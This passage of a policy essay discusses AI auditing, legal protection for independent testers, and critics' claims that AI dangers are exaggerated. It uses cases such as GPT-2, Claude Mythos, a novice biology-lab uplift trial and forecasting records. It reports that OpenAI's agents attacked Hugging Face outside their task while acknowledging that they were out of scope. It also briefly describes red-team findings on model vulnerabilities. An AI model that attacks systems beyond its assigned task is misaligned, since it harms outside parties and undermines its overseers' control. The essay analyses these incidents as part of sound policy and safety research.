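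An auditor with only two clients has less to lose. If it is honest it keeps one, so the chance of detection has to exceed 50% before honesty pays. Frontier AI has few developers, so most auditors will have few frontier clients. An accreditor would therefore have to re-check a large share of the audits, or use fines as well as bans. (An auditor with other business or a reputation to protect would have more at stake than this example assumes.)

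Taking away an auditor's licence is also difficult when few others in the industry are qualified. If the accreditor barred one, developers might have to wait months for a replacement. The accreditor would have to hire its own staff from the same small pool of experts, some of whom might hope to work for the auditors or developers later.

CAISI would be a sensible place to house an accreditor because it already employs people who can judge technical work. But $10 million isn't enough for its existing job, and an accreditor that reported informally to the White House would struggle to convince anyone it was neutral. A separate board with guaranteed funding and a duty to publish would be safer, though slower to set up.

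Hatheway prefers to rely less on commercial auditors. She proposes a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and funding from governments and philanthropists. The institutes would try to replicate companies' safety claims and publish the results. They would not have to compete for clients, but without a legal right to examine unreleased models, they could do little more than METR does now.

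### Protection for uninvited testers

Accreditation doesn't help people who test a public model without an invitation. A developer can close their accounts for breaking its rules, even if they did so only to test a safeguard. In the United States, these testers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. OpenAI stopped its systems from banning AISI's accounts during their joint work, but an unknown graduate student can't count on the same treatment.

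In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbour" to people who test their systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue the testers or suspend their accounts, provided the testers followed rules for disclosing what they found.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

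These conditions answer much of the objection that criminals could claim to be testers, since a criminal who stole data or attacked a hospital would get no protection. Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. AISI meant no harm when its agents approached real programmers in July, but a law that excused every well-meaning tester would have left those programmers without a remedy. Legal protection should probably cover a tester who breaks a company's terms of service but not one who releases a powerful agent onto strangers' systems, which would give testers good reason to check the internet connection before starting.

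## Do cautious institutions exaggerate the danger or protect incumbents?

Giving outside testers more legal power makes sense only if their warnings are reasonably accurate and the rules they ask for serve the public. Some critics say cautious institutions exaggerate the danger or shield the largest companies from competition. Others think caution lets China catch up, or keeps useful technology from people who need it.

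### Are the warnings inflated?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for research behind today's AI boom. He has "zero concerns" about AI wiping out humanity or about the rogue agents of 2026, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed".

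LeCun is right about the test environments. But nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that the agents acknowledged the attack was outside their task. LeCun also calls the incidents "totally preventable", but that isn't very reassuring, because a rich company had several warnings and still didn't prevent the attack. If the problem is bad engineering, someone outside the company should probably check the engineering.

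The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical in a different way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it like a separate species that might become superintelligent. In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of the chance of AI ending humanity are too unreliable to inform policy, and they still list that essay among their most important in *At a glance*.

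They don't think AI is harmless, though. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they warn that AI could give attackers an advantage over poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids. They also count auditing requirements among the measures that people on both sides of the debate support. Gary Marcus, another prominent sceptic, likewise accepts that AI poses many real risks, but says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that the constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse.

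These sceptics object mostly to predictions of extinction, which come more from campaigners and employees than from evaluators' reports. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists rarely questioned these claims because they assumed that the people who make the technology know best. This criticism is fair, because someone who trains models knows a lot about how they behave but has no special knowledge of whether governments or armies could stop one.

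### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Critics often cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, as an example of exaggerated danger. GPT-2 looks very weak now, but at the time OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

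OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was milder than the headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release". The company called its decision to delay the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Still, the delay probably didn't prevent much harm. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, over two months before OpenAI released the original. If the model had been very dangerous, serious misuse could have started then. The copy was less well known, so this isn't a perfect test. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the danger, but few people lost anything by waiting nine months for the full model.

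When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos for similar reasons in 2026, AISI tested the model and published its evaluation within a week, according to CEPA, a think tank. The public therefore didn't have to rely on Anthropic's word. An outside test like this can confirm an accurate warning or expose an exaggerated one.

But warnings also get exaggerated when others repeat them. CEPA says AISI warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", but the network Mythos got through was a small, weakly defended simulation. CEPA also says AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons. However, AISI's vulnerability reports covered two products, and OpenAI says a real attacker would have struggled to find some of the flaws. Any exaggeration in these claims came from CEPA, not AISI.

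### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best experimental evidence of exaggeration concerns biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

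Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict these results. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the others were experts in biosecurity or virology.

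| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters typically expected AI to help a lot, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, though the groups were so small that the differences between them could be due to chance. This supports the sceptics, because anyone relying on expert opinion before the trial would have worried too much about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025.

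But the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes in either group, the trial would have missed a true doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

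We also can't tell from the trial how much newer models would help. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what researchers at SecureBio and RAND found when they read participants' conversations with the models. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right fragments, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, 56 apparently asked for the right ones. But many also asked for extra fragments, and their notebooks show they used the wrong ones in the laboratory.

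Only 29 people in the AI group used the right fragments with the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models may therefore have held people back as much as poor manual skill did. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. That makes a larger effect plausible, but novices might not be able to follow the better advice, so someone would have to repeat the trial to find out.

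How much AI helps novices depends heavily on the setting. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but all the tasks were on a computer. Biologists at SecureBio doubt that the remaining gap between computer tasks and laboratory work will protect anyone for long. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

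The researchers also supplied all the trial's equipment and materials, which a terrorist would have to buy without getting caught. But a terrorist could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, and might already be a trained biologist. Writing for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors pointed out that it tested only novices and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author wants a similar trial about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, which developers could easily afford between them.

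By contrast, experts have underestimated the models themselves. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on standard tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, and AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through its hardest simulated network. These are only a few cases, but experts may tend to underestimate how fast models improve and overestimate how much each improvement helps an untrained person. If so, we should take test scores seriously as a sign of what is coming, but be more sceptical of claims that a high score proves novices can already do harm.

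### Does caution favour large firms?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the rules meant to restrain it to work in its favour. He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

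The economic argument that safety rules can protect incumbents is sound. Suppose a rule requires every company to get a basic outside audit, which costs $500,000 a year regardless of the company's size. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on the audit, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.001%. The large company might welcome the rule even if the audits found nothing, because it would drive out small competitors.

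Anthropic itself had made much the same argument in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), which warns that expensive compliance favours larger businesses. It proposes a small set of required tests for only the largest AI systems.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, follows this approach with its $500 million revenue threshold, so the start-up in the example would be exempt from the law's heaviest duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to this threshold in his reply to Sacks and added that start-ups are among the company's most important customers.

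But a revenue threshold of $500 million doesn't help a mid-sized challenger that has just passed it. A developer of that size that spends $5 million a year on compliance gives up 1% of its revenue, 100 times the share that a rival with $50 billion in revenue gives up by spending the same amount. This is a real disadvantage, though $5 million is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model.

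OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed California's bills on AI auditing. A company might support audits because it thinks they make AI safer, or because they would burden its rivals and perhaps give it some protection in court. A better test of motive is whether a company accepts rules that burden it more than they burden its competitors. Anthropic does reasonably well on this test, because SB 53 binds it more tightly than it binds most start-ups. If Anthropic was trying to capture the government, it had also achieved little by June 2026, when the government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days.

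The charge of regulatory capture is most convincing for open models. People can run these models without paying Anthropic, and users can remove any filter the developers add. A rule requiring filters that users can't remove would therefore eliminate free competitors. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it was "not an impartial actor" on this question, and wanted trusted third parties to define the unacceptable misuses and test both open and closed models. That is a sensible answer, provided Anthropic doesn't choose the third parties.

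Companies can also benefit without writing any rules. ITWeb's opinion article *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that firms that promise extraordinary capabilities can make themselves indispensable advisers on how to govern those capabilities. If officials spend their time on the dangers that developers talk about most, they have less time for those that developers would rather not discuss.

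### Does caution give China the lead?

US Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known version of this objection in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that the AI future wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Officials in 2026 also resisted blaming the industry as a whole. Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", as Forlini reported.

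How much China would gain from longer testing of American models depends on whether the delays accumulate from one model to the next. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If every American developer tested each model for four more weeks but kept training the next one in the meantime, the lead would shrink to about six months and stay there.

If developers instead had to stop using each new model internally until testing ended, they might make a quarter less progress each year. They would lose about three months of their lead over Chinese developers annually, and all of it in a little over two years. This assumes that Chinese developers keep up their pace, although they might slow down too if they learn partly from American models. The objection is therefore weak against a few weeks of pre-release testing, but serious against long restrictions on internal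 use.

Some company heads seem to think the United States can set standards without losing its lead. Sam Altman has called for an American-led forum to set them, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported an American standards body, according to CEPA. Their companies would presumably have a say in those standards, so both men have an interest in what they recommend.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what the public loses through caution. Restricting a model to stop the few who would misuse it also limits everyone who would use it well. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals. The government later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

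Some critics also doubt that restrictions on AI would work for long, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would eventually have to license new models and restrict open ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay instead recommends working on "resilience", for example by repairing vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic DNA, because these measures help no matter whose model an attacker uses.

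The best reply is that building resilience takes time, and a few months' delay can provide some. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, saying that voluntary pre-release evaluations, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They mainly object to what they call extraordinary intervention, which restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible and bypasses normal lawmaking. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 arguably did all three. An outside test with published results does none of them, unless the government makes it a condition of release.

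### Who funds the people who worry?

LeCun says that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a threat to humanity. The field is close-knit. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of AI safety work. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario denies being an effective altruist.

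Funding can bias a field even if nobody lies. In the earlier example of five honest evaluators, a company could hire the one who put the risk of a serious accident at 1%. A donor who is already worried may prefer to fund the one who said 5%. Researchers who conclude that AI isn't very dangerous may also move to another subject, and those who stay then hear less disagreement.

The biology trial shows how researchers can protect a result from this kind of pressure. Two of its funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, might have preferred a reassuring result, while Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, might have preferred an alarming one. But the researchers had registered their main measure of success before the trial began, and those who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.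 The result was less alarming than most experts expected, and the board let the researchers publish it.

Most evaluators' judgements about risk don't have these protections. Donors could pay a few sceptics to criticise draft reports, which would cost very little compared with the $71 million that METR's supporters have pledged.

Some staff at AISI and the big developers have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear that their work could cause serious harm, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini cites. This makes it harder to believe that they are exaggerating for money, but frightened people can still misjudge a risk. LeCun thinks that "paranoia" leads people in AI companies to make bad decisions.

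### How to score a warning that doesn't come true

A warning that doesn't come true may have been wrong. It may also have prompted someone to prevent the harm, or it may have been a reasonable warning about an unlikely event.

Predictions of extinction are almost impossible to score. If humanity is still here in ten years, someone who put the risk at 10% will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who said 1% will have given it 99%. Survival favours the second person by a factor of only 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. (If the outcome goes the other way, nobody will be keeping score.)

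Smaller predictions tell us more, because there can be many of them. If a forecaster gives 100 separate events a 10% chance each, about 10 should happen. If only two do, the forecaster is almost certainly exaggerating, since an accurate one would do that badly about once in 500 times. (This assumes the events are independent. A single cause, such as one very capable model, could make many of them happen together.)

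Judging whether a precaution prevented harm requires a comparison with somewhere that didn't take it. Before 2000, some people predicted that computers would misread the new year's date and cause an apocalypse. ITWeb points out that the fault was real and took a lot of work to repair. Little went wrong, but countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures. This suggests that the worst warnings were exaggerated, although those countries benefited from software that companies elsewhere had fixed.

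Open models provide a similar comparison for AI, because nobody can enforce safeguards on them. If they catch up with a restricted model and the harm its developer warned about still doesn't appear, the developer's safeguards probably did little to prevent it. But defenders may have repaired their systems before the open models caught up, so forecasters should also state which repairs they assume.

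Parry and colleagues have collected forecasts that could one day distinguish between these explanations. In their first survey, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. If no such outbreak happens in 2028, we would have almost no evidence about which estimate was better.

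But the forecasters also predicted that in a repeat of the trial, 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks using 2026 models, and 11% using 2030 models. If a repeat found 25% with AI and 5% without, they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%. Anyone who repeated the trial could therefore check the forecasters' view of AI within months, and would know in advance how much the result should change their view of the danger.

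Sceptics should make forecasts like these too. LeCun and Hubinger could each predict how many outside organisations AI agents will break into during tests in 2027. AISI named a test and a year in its prediction about its hardest simulated network, so everyone could see that the prediction was wrong.
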